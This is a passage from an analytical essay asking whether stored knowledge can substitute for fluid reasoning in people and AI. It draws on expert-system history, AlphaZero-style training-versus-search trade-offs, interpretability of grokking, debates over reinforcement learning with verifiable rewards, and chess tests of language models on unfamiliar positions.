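The pianist study is inconclusive because a sample of 57 could easily miss such an effect. The pianists also all had working memories within the normal human range. Nobody knows what practice would do for a pianist with a tenth of the usual capacity, which is closer to what Tyre imagines for AI.

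In 2012 Hambrick and colleagues found a case where knowledge did make an ability irrelevant. They asked people with varying experience of geology to map the mostly hidden bedrock of the Tobacco Root Mountains in Montana, working in the field. People with better spatial ability drew better maps if they knew little geology, but spatial ability made no detectable difference among those who knew a lot. A geologist who recognises a typical fold doesn't need to work out its shape in three dimensions.

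Ageing offers another test, because fluid abilities decline while knowledge lasts. In 1984 Timothy Salthouse studied 74 typists aged 19 to 72. The older ones reacted more slowly in laboratory tests but typed as fast as the younger ones. Salthouse limited how many upcoming characters they could see, and found that the older typists relied on reading further ahead, which gave their fingers more time to prepare. Neil Charness found that among chess players of equal strength, the older ones remembered less of a position and examined fewer continuations, but chose equally good moves.

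Compensation was weaker elsewhere. In 1990, Salthouse and colleagues tested architects' spatial visualisation. The architects did better than other people, but the gap between older and younger architects was about as large as in the general population. Joy Taylor and colleagues followed 118 pilots aged 40 to 69 for three years and found that better-qualified pilots performed better in a flight simulator and declined less, although older pilots started with lower scores.

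The typists and chess players did their usual tasks, whereas the architects worked on abstract puzzles that their jobs had not taught them to solve. The architects' results suggest that decades of relevant work preserve performance on that work better than they preserve the underlying ability, but they don't show that older architects design worse buildings. Studies of this kind may exaggerate how well experience compensates for declining ability, because people who can no longer cope tend to leave the profession before anyone tests them.

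### Programs built from written knowledge

In the 1960s many AI researchers hoped to find methods of reasoning that would work on any problem. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, became convinced that knowledge mattered more. In 1965 he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began work on DENDRAL, a program that identified organic molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks a substance into fragments and weighs them. A chemical formula with twenty carbon atoms can describe millions of different molecules, and checking all of them against the data was impractical. Feigenbaum's team therefore gave the program chemists' rules about how molecules break apart, which excluded most of the candidates before the program had to check them.

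MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It had roughly 500 rules of the form "if these findings are present, then this organism is a likely cause", each with a number for how strongly the findings supported the conclusion. It did little reasoning beyond chaining these rules together. In a test published in 1979, outside specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

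The team then removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the part that chained rules together. With new rules about lung disease, the same simple reasoner could interpret breathing tests. Changing only the knowledge had produced a different expert, roughly as we would expect for narrow, well-understood work if Tyre is right.

These programs were useless outside their subjects. Douglas Lenat, another AI researcher, liked to point out that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a rusty car had measles. The program had no rule that cars don't catch diseases, because no dermatologist had thought to mention it.

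In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), Lenat and Feigenbaum argue that a system performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can bring to a task, including methods and rules of thumb as well as facts. They call this the knowledge principle. Their breadth hypothesis adds that a problem solver in an unexpected situation often has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with a distant subject. On this view, a program fails on unfamiliar problems because it knows too little about the rest of the world, and more knowledge would fix this. The breadth hypothesis is therefore an early and strong version of the claim that knowledge can replace fluid reasoning.

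Cyc, which Lenat had started in 1984, put the hypothesis into practice. His staff wrote common-sense facts into a computer in formal logic, such as that people stay dead once they die and that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat and Feigenbaum planned three stages. First, people would enter knowledge by hand. Once Cyc knew enough, it would learn faster by reading. When it had caught up with what people know, it would do its own research.

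Cyc never got far beyond the first stage. In the mid-1980s, Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By his death in 2023, the database held tens of millions of statements, and people were still adding to it. Cyc did find paying users, including the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors used it to search patient records with questions in ordinary English. But it never showed the broad competence that Lenat had expected broad knowledge to produce.

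Project Halo, a test in the early 2000s, showed how expensive this approach was. Three teams, one from Lenat's company, encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook so that their programs could answer unseen exam questions. The best results were roughly equivalent to a 3 out of 5 on the American Advanced Placement exam, and the encoding cost about $10,000 a page.

Cyc's failure counts against the breadth hypothesis only if Cyc had the right kind of knowledge. Knowledge learned from data has a better chance of replacing reasoning than knowledge written by hand, for three reasons. First, people can write down only what they can put into words, which leaves out much of their expertise. Chase and Simon noted that a chess master's perception of the board is too fast to describe and probably hidden even from the master, so interviewing him could not have captured his 50,000 chunks. Second, logical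 rules apply only to cases that match them exactly, whereas a trained neural network can respond to a case that merely resembles its examples. Third, a language model reads a page for far less than a cent.

Lenat's staff gave Cyc sound logic and more than a thousand specialised methods of inference, but it often couldn't find the few relevant facts among millions in a reasonable time, and adding knowledge gave it more to search through. Tyre concedes that language models can't use their library of concepts as deftly as people do, which is a milder version of the same problem.

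### Game programs with and without search

Board games allow a cleaner test because a game program's knowledge and its reasoning are separate pieces of software. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, has a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A second component, Monte Carlo tree search, follows promising moves and the replies to them, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and revises its assessment of the first move. The program can also play without search by choosing the move the network rates highest.

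In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's playing strength with and without search. With five seconds of search per move, the program reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Its neural network alone reached 3,055. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

Even without search, the network was rated only 89 points below the earlier AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and that version searched ahead on 176 graphics processors. An earlier AlphaGo network, also without search, had won 85% of its games against Pachi, a leading open-source program that did search, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). Trained knowledge had replaced the search of an older program, but the newer program was still far stronger when it searched.

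The network's knowledge came from search. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and no human games. For each move in its training games against itself, it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network first suggested. The training procedure then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeated. After training, the network could make judgements in one step that had previously required a long search.

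This is amortised computation on a very large scale. The first version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, running 1,600 simulations for each move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is about 1.6 trillion simulated continuations.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, then the leading conventional engine. AlphaZero still won their 100-game match without losing a game. Its better evaluation of each position made up for examining almost 900 times fewer, although the two programs ran on very different hardware. Stockfish's developers later added a small neural network to its fast search, so Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, both combine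 learned evaluation with search. By April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3,652 on a leading computer chess list and Leela Chess Zero 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

### Grandmaster chess without looking ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to put as much of Stockfish's search as possible into a network that doesn't search. They downloaded 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one machine about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the program scores every legal move and picks the best.

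The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level. The network can't have done this by memorising positions, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that aren't in the training data. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, only 1.3% of which began from a position it had trained on.

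The comparison with people somewhat overstates the network's ability, since human players also have little time to reason in a fast game. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because humans and programs have separate rating pools. But chess masters who examined its games also found that most of its losses to programs came from a single tactical mistake, which an opponent that searched ahead could find and exploit.

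The network also sometimes failed to win games from winning positions. It has no memory of its plan, so when several moves looked certain to win, it could switch between different winning lines without making progress. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the program wasn't entirely free of search.

They also ran a tournament between programs with and without search. The table gives the ratings and each network's expected score against the version that searches, calculated with the standard Elo formula.

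| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search | Expected score of the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, choosing by move probabilities | 1,777 | 2,470 | 2% |
| AlphaZero, choosing by estimated result | 1,992 | 2,470 | 6% |
| Leela, choosing by move probabilities | 2,292 | 2,858 | 4% |
| Leela, choosing by estimated result | 2,418 | 2,858 | 7% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, against the Stockfish that taught it | 2,299 | 2,711 | 9% |

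A program that chooses moves by their estimated result looks one move ahead, because it applies each legal move and evaluates the new position. The versions of AlphaZero and Leela that used search ran 400 simulations per move.

Leela's network, looking only one move ahead, came within 52 points of AlphaZero with its full search and solved slightly more of the puzzles, 95.9% against 95.6%. Better knowledge had therefore replaced nearly all of an older program's search. Yet search still added 440 points to Leela, almost as much as the 478 it added to AlphaZero. As in Hambrick's results with the pianists, more knowledge raised performance without making the other ingredient, in this case search, much less useful. The two programs differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough comparison.

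Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that a newer Leela design outperforms their networks of similar size with less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes that design, gives an example of the network correctly judging a fortress to be a draw. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break. A search of limited depth may miss the draw because the stronger side appears to be winning at every step, so in such positions knowledge can do better than more search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) says that a later Leela network has grandmaster strength using move probabilities alone, though the paper's test against a person was a 5–0 win over a player rated a little above 2100, well below a grandmaster.

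"Without search" may also understate the computation inside these networks. A transformer processes a position through a series of layers, each of which can build on the results of the one before, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a network might use successive layers to carry out steps of a calculation. When they kept the number of parameters fixed, a 16-layer network solved 81% of the puzzles and a four-layer network solved 41%, but using 32 layers brought no further gain. Some of what looks like stored knowledge may therefore be a short, fast form of looking ahead, learned in training.

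Ruoss and colleagues' method has a limit that self-play doesn't, because a network trained to imitate Stockfish is unlikely to become much better than the version it imitates. Their largest network was still rated 412 points below Stockfish, and they couldn't tell whether a larger one would close the gap.

### How much training replaces how much search?

Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured how much knowledge gained in training can substitute for search during play in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saving copies at intervals during training. He chose small boards partly because an existing program could play them perfectly, which gave him a fixed standard of strength. He then had the saved networks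 play on the 9×9 board with different amounts of search, from a single evaluation to a tree of 512.

He found that ten times as much computation in training allowed about fifteen times less computation during play, with no loss of strength. The relationship was a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and it continued until the program was making only one evaluation per move. If T is the computation spent on training and s is the computation spent on search for each move, then at a fixed strength

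s = k / T^1.18

where k depends on the strength required, and 1.18 is the logarithm of 15 to base 10. The formula gives the following prices for thinking less.

| Reduction in search per move | Increase in training needed |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 15 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | about 50 times |
| 500 times | about 200 times |

A program is trained once but searches on every move, so the best balance between training and search depends on how much it will play. Suppose it will make N moves, using T units of computation for training and s units for search on each move. Under the formula above, total computation, T + N × s, is smallest when T = 1.18 × N × s, which means slightly more than half of it goes to training. If the developer then expects the program to play a hundred times as many moves, the new minimum has about eight times as much training and about a twelfth as much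 search per move.

The same logic applies to Ruoss and colleagues' network. It took 57 milliseconds to choose a move, while Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds under the settings that produced the training data. At that rate, the network would have to play about 520 million moves to make up for the 24 years of Stockfish's time, leaving aside the computation used to train the network and the fact that it plays less well. One person would never play that many moves, but a program that thousands of people use every day could.

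Jones had expected a given improvement in play to require much less computation during a game than in training. He attributes the difference to the fact that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position that may arise. Training is therefore worthwhile only if the program will use the results often enough.

The computation needed to prepare for everything also rises steeply as a game becomes more varied. In Jones's experiments with Hex, learning perfect play took seven times as much computation each time the board grew by one row and one column. At that rate, going from 9×9 to the common 11×11 board would take about 50 times as much. Chess and Go are far more complex than small-board Hex, and nobody has shown that the trade-off Jones measured between training and search applies to them. If it did apply to Go, replacing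 a search of 1,600 simulations would take about 530 times as much training, and AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run would take 58 years on the same hardware.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that AlphaZero's strength also rose predictably with training computation in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, at similar rates. Jones's Hex data gave a different rate, possibly because of the game or the way he enlarged his networks. But the 2022 study measured only the returns to training, so Jones's figure for the trade-off between training and search still comes from one game.

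### Why games favour stored knowledge

Training could replace search so smoothly in Hex because the rules never change and the positions a program faces in play resemble those it has practised. The program can generate as many practice games as its developers can pay for, and the rules determine exactly who won each one. It can also try out any sequence of moves freely and without error, so search during training always produces reliable examples for the network to learn from.

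Even a small change to the game makes stored knowledge less useful. In Fischer random chess, the rules for moving pieces are almost unchanged, but the pieces on each player's back row start in a shuffled order. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on it without further training, and its rating against other programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539. They didn't test the larger networks, which may have learned more general patterns. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) found that language models also play worse, and make more illegal moves, as positions become less familiar.

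Tree search doesn't depend on practice the way the network does. If a programmer changes the rules of the game, the search can explore the new game at once, though inefficiently until the network has trained on it. By Cotton-Barratt's definition, the search supplies the program's fluid intelligence, so Jones's exchange rate directly measures crystallised intelligence replacing fluid intelligence.

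Chollet's definition gives a different result. Programmers wrote the search procedure and supplied the rules, so the program didn't have to figure out how an unfamiliar game works. AlphaGo Zero also needed millions of games to learn what a person can learn from thousands, and more training or search on Go would not help it learn a new game faster. The game experiments therefore show that stored knowledge can replace much of the computation on a familiar kind of problem, but not whether it can replace the ability to learn a new kind from a few examples.

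## Where does the reasoning ability of language models come from?

When a language model solves a problem, it may be recalling the answer from its training text, applying a procedure it learned there, or working out a method it has never seen. Tyre's argument depends on models having learned procedures, because remembered answers help little with new questions. If models can work out their own methods, they have more fluid intelligence than Tyre assumes, and his argument would matter less.

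Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from correct answers alone, so they have looked for evidence in the training documents, inside the networks and in how models change during reinforcement learning.

### Tracing answers to training documents

The most direct way to find out whether a document matters to an answer is to delete the document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. This would take a full training run for every document. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. It calculates how the model's weights would shift if one document counted slightly more in training, and then how that shift would change the probability of the answer:

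influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its error in predicting document x, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The last term, ∇L, gives the direction in which the document pushes the weights. H describes how the overall training error curves around the current weights, and its inverse converts the push into an estimate of where the weights would settle. The first term measures how sensitive the answer is to that movement. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10^19 entries, so the method uses an approximation. To check it, Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a smaller set of training data and retrained a model. The model's accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

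Ruis and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions required doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a simple equation. For every question, they ranked 5 million documents from the pretraining data by influence on the model's answer and searched the top 500 for the correct answer.

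| Answer found among the 500 most influential documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

A wider search of the data found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents containing those answers had little influence. The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for each of the 20 slope questions included at least one that explained the slope formula or implemented it in code. One was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line, which contained none of the numbers in the questions.

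A document that strongly influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. This pattern held in three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for most factual questions. It mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, so a shared style of wording can't fully explain it.

These results suggest that the models had crystallised procedures as well as answers. For example, a model that has learned the slope formula can use it on any new pair of points, which it could not do if it had stored only the answers to past problems. This supports Tyre, because each procedure covers far more cases than appear in the documents the model learned it from.

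But the evidence has gaps. The 5 million documents were a small sample of the pretraining data, and a rare document outside the sample might contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant. They also ignored later fine-tuning, and neither model had gone through the long reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models.

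Ruis and colleagues chose simple kinds of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. One was calculating a slope, which many textbooks and websites explain. Documents that influenced one kind of calculation generally didn't have a similar influence on another. The study therefore can't show whether a model can choose between several unfamiliar methods, combine them, or invent one that its training text doesn't contain.

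### An algorithm inside a small network

Influence functions show which documents mattered, but not what the model learned from them. In very small networks, researchers can sometimes read the learned procedure directly from the weights. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their network added numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping back to 0 at 113, so 100 + 50 was 37.

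There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It quickly got all of these right but still failed on the rest, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Beckmann and Queloz say that a researcher first noticed it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

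The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. For a frequency k, the angle for a is 2πka/113. The network combines the sines and cosines of the two angles using the same identities that pupils learn in trigonometry. It then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. But with a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for five frequencies. The correct answer scores 1 on all five, while the scores of wrong answers largely cancel out.

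Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's computation. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, but performance improved slightly when they removed all the others. They also found that the rotation method had been growing gradually before accuracy jumped. The jump came when a training rule that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers.

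The network learned this algorithm without anyone programming it. Once training stops, though, the network can use it only for addition on a clock of one size. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a separate network trained on modular multiplication learns to convert multiplication into addition using a kind of logarithm. A slide rule works on the same principle. A person who understood addition might notice the connection and save some effort, but the addition network would need further training even to attempt multiplication.

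In Chollet's terms, training acquired the skill and the finished network only applies it. Training was also inefficient, needing nearly a third of all possible cases and thousands of repetitions. A general procedure can therefore be purely crystallised knowledge, and solving unseen cases of a practised task isn't enough to show fluid intelligence.

The network is tiny compared with an LLM and only did addition, so its neat algorithm may not be typical. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even on this task, changing the training settings can produce different mechanisms. Nobody has described all of an LLM's reasoning in comparable detail.

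### Does reinforcement learning create new ability?

Pretraining explains how a model could learn procedures that people wrote down. RLVR might add procedures that nobody wrote down, because the model learns from its own attempts, or it might only make the model use its existing procedures more reliably. In the second case, human text would still limit which procedures a model could use after RLVR, and Tyre couldn't rely on RLVR to fill out his lattice of superhuman skills.

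The usual test compares a model before reinforcement learning (the base model) with the same model afterwards. Researchers let each model try a problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The share of problems solved is called pass@k. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts therefore has a pass@1 of 1% on that problem but a pass@100 of 63%.

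A high pass@1 means that a model is reliable, while pass@k at large k shows whether it can find a solution at all. One model can score higher on pass@1 and another on pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 5% of attempts. After RLVR, the model solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@k at large k falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

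| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 56% | almost 100% |
| After RLVR | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better with only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

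A base model with hundreds of attempts could reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning in its answers to the hardest school-mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. They also found that the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the model solved after RLVR. They concluded that RLVR had made good solutions more likely without adding fundamentally new ones.

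A correct chain of thought shows that a model can write a valid solution, but it doesn't prove that the model used that solution to reach its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested how much models' answers depended on their written reasoning, using 40 kinds of generated puzzle. On 19 of them, the answers depended on it less after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) than before.

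Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did increase the range of problems the learning model could solve. This suggests that new methods have to come from a teacher. But the teacher in their example, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show where the teacher's methods came from.

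More recent work shows that RLVR may need to change only a small share of a model's token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME competition problems. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%.

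The trained model's choices contributed something that the base model didn't reliably supply. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the base model's own preferred token at the points of disagreement, pass@1 reached only 14.7%. The 4% figure doesn't show that the base model already had nearly all the ability. The average solution was about 6,200 tokens long, so 4% is roughly 250 interventions, and each one affects everything that follows. A chess player given a grandmaster's move once every 25 moves might play much better without having known those moves.

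*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which studied a smaller model and easier problems, found stronger evidence that the base model already had the ability. It identified 29 school-mathematics problems that the model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, the paper reports that longer training modestly improved reasoning itself, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting.

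### Cases where training goes further

The main theoretical reason to expect a limit is that RLVR can reinforce only what a model produces. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and gets eight attempts at it, has less than one chance in a thousand of earning any reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal version of this argument, under which such methods can't make progress if the base model never generates a correct answer.

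But a model changes during training, so its initial success rate doesn't have to limit it permanently. Practice on easier problems can enable it to solve harder ones. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network would practically never have beaten a professional. It improved because its opponent was always a version of itself, so it always won some of its games.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives the clearest example in a language model. A 4-billion-parameter model couldn't fully solve any of 100 test problems from an artificial family of programming tasks, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages on 742 other problems from the family, it solved all 100. The base model's failure in at least 12,800 attempts suggests its average success rate was below about one in 4,000. Training in stages can get round the lack of reward for full solutions, for instance by first giving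 partial credit for programs that pass some of the tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also attributes the limit on standard RLVR to missing rewards and argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome it.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and programming extensively because the internet is full of both. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found no expansion of the model's abilities in those subjects, while researchers using artificial tasks did.

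New skills also seem to need old ones as components. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills if earlier training had taught it each skill separately. Even then, the model may not learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one type of geometry problem from 13% to about 80%, but it didn't improve accuracy on problems that combined two separately trained skills, finding greatest common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

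Higher scores alone don't settle the dispute. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 54.8% on logic puzzles but only 14.7% on mathematics. The larger gain on puzzles fits the idea that RLVR helps most where pretraining covered less, but it could also mean that the model was using its existing abilities badly before the training.

### When the number of attempts becomes absurd

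One participant in the debate over Tyre's argument objected that Yue and colleagues' result probably doesn't extend to the hardest problems that leading models solve. He believed OpenAI built GPT-5.1 on a base model about as good as GPT-4o's. GPT-5.1 uses more than 30,000 tokens of reasoning to solve some difficult math problems, and he thought GPT-4o's base model would need far more than 1,000 attempts to solve them. OpenAI hasn't confirmed his guess about the base model, but his objection doesn't depend on this example.

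Suppose a proof requires 50 correct decisions in a row. If a base model makes each decision correctly half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a quadrillion attempts. If training raises its success rate on each decision to 95%, it will succeed about once in 13. The base model could already make each decision correctly, and so in a sense could already complete the whole proof, but only the trained model could do so in practice.

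Yue and colleagues accept that pass@k loses its meaning at extreme values of k, because even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. They answer that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is feasible. This is a good defence of their conclusion about the problems they tested, but it doesn't show that base models can solve, in any realistic number of attempts, the much harder problems that newer systems solve after far more reinforcement learning. They leave open whether models from larger training runs would eventually surpass their base models.

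The disagreement is partly about words. Training that raises a model's success rate from one in a quadrillion to one in 13 can be described as drawing out an old ability or creating a new one. For automation, the practical difference matters more than the label. Training here replaced an impossible amount of search, much as extra training reduced the search that Jones's Hex programs needed during play. It doesn't follow that the model has become more fluid in Chollet's sense, because it acquired the skill by practising that kind of problem.

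### Copied performance or practised skill?

Benson-Tilsen and Tyre interpret this differently. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes general intelligence from performance, which is doing particular tasks well. In people, general intelligence produces performance, so performance is good evidence of it. But performance can have other sources. A chess program gets it from search, and an LLM gets it largely by learning from text in which people recorded the results of their thinking.

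Imagine a student who has copied the notebooks of a thousand good engineers. By applying the methods in them, the student could answer questions across all of engineering, including many that appear in none of the notebooks. These answers wouldn't show that the student could have developed the methods, because the notebooks would explain the answers just as well. Benson-Tilsen thinks LLMs are in roughly this position, and that their copied performance is broad because people used general intelligence to produce the text. He accepts that models gain further ability from RLVR and from reasoning while they work, but expects this ability to be less general. He also thinks training may capture fragments of general intelligence, and that it's hard to tell how much is missing.

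Tyre mostly agrees with this model, but he thinks RLVR now contributes more, and copying less, than Benson-Tilsen supposes. He expects trial and error to take models beyond what people wrote down, as it did with AlphaGo. Models learn little from each attempt, but he doesn't think this matters much, because AlphaZero also learned less from each game than a person would and became superhuman by playing a huge number of games. Tyre was surprised by how much reasoning GPT-4 could do before the recent growth of RLVR. He suspects human text contains more of the underlying processes of thought than he had expected.

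Another participant took a position between theirs. He argued that RLVR crystallises skills which then show up as real fluid reasoning within the subjects it covers, but that outside those subjects the model falls back on the weaker reasoning it got from pretraining. If he is right, a model could adapt well to a new problem in competition mathematics but badly to an equally new problem in a field that RLVR didn't cover.

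The influence-function study fits Benson-Tilsen's account of pretraining, since the models relied on methods that people had written down. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that RLVR added little beyond those methods in small models on well-covered subjects. The results on artificial programming tasks favour Tyre's view, because the model learned to do something it had never managed in thousands of attempts. None of these experiments shows how much of a leading model's ability comes from each source.

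A more decisive experiment would be to pretrain a model without any document that explains or uses a particular method, such as proof by induction, and then give it RLVR on problems that need induction, arranged from easy to hard. If the model rediscovered induction and used it reliably, trial and error could supply a general method that it hadn't seen people use. If it improved only at problems it could solve by other means, that would support Benson-Tilsen's view that models depend on copied methods.

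Rediscovering one method wouldn't show that the model had acquired whatever produces such methods, so the experiment would have to continue with other methods. If each new method took as much practice as the last, RLVR would be adding skills one at a time. Tyre's lattice could still grow that way. If later methods took much less practice, even in subjects with little in common, the model would be getting better at learning. That would be evidence of growing general intelligence, and evidence against Benson-Tilsen's expectation that the ability gained from RLVR stays narrow.

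## What happens when a task is unlike anything in training?

If a language model works mainly from practised procedures, it should do worse as problems become less like the ones it practised on. This is hard to test because developers seldom disclose what their models trained on. Chess makes testing easier because public databases show how often people have reached a given position. A model's training data almost certainly covers a position that has occurred in thousands of master games, but almost certainly not one that a computer has just generated by placing pieces at random.

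### Chess positions that nobody has played

Pleiss and colleagues built three sets of 500 chess positions on this principle. Each familiar position occurs in at least 1,000 games in a database of master games. To make the near-familiar positions, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the usual starting position and kept the result if it wasn't in the database. To make the artificial positions, a program put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

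Each model received a position as a line of text and had to reply with one move. Stockfish then measured, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), how much the move worsened the player's position. An illegal move counted as the maximum loss, 1,000 centipawns.

GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 11.7 centipawns per move on familiar chess positions and 299 on artificial ones, about the value of a knight or bishop. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking off, made illegal moves in 2.2% of familiar positions, 17% of near-familiar ones and 72% of artificial ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on its lowest reasoning setting, made them in 0.2% of familiar positions and 51.6% of artificial ones.

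The illegal moves are more telling than the poor ones. Anyone might choose a poor move in a bizarre position, but a knight moves the same way in every position. These models seem to have learned a way to find legal moves that works reliably only on boards that look normal.

Reasoning helped on all three sets. The table compares GPT-5 with minimal and moderate reasoning. The table's figures differ slightly from the 11.7 and 299 above because each model wrote its move in two notations, and the table uses the second.

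| GPT-5 | Familiar | Near-familiar | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, minimal reasoning | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| Average loss, moderate reasoning | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Reduction in centipawns | 46 | 371 | 551 |
| Reduction as a percentage | 83% | 84% | 66% |
| Legal moves, minimal reasoning | 97% | 79% | 35% |
| Legal moves, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 88% |

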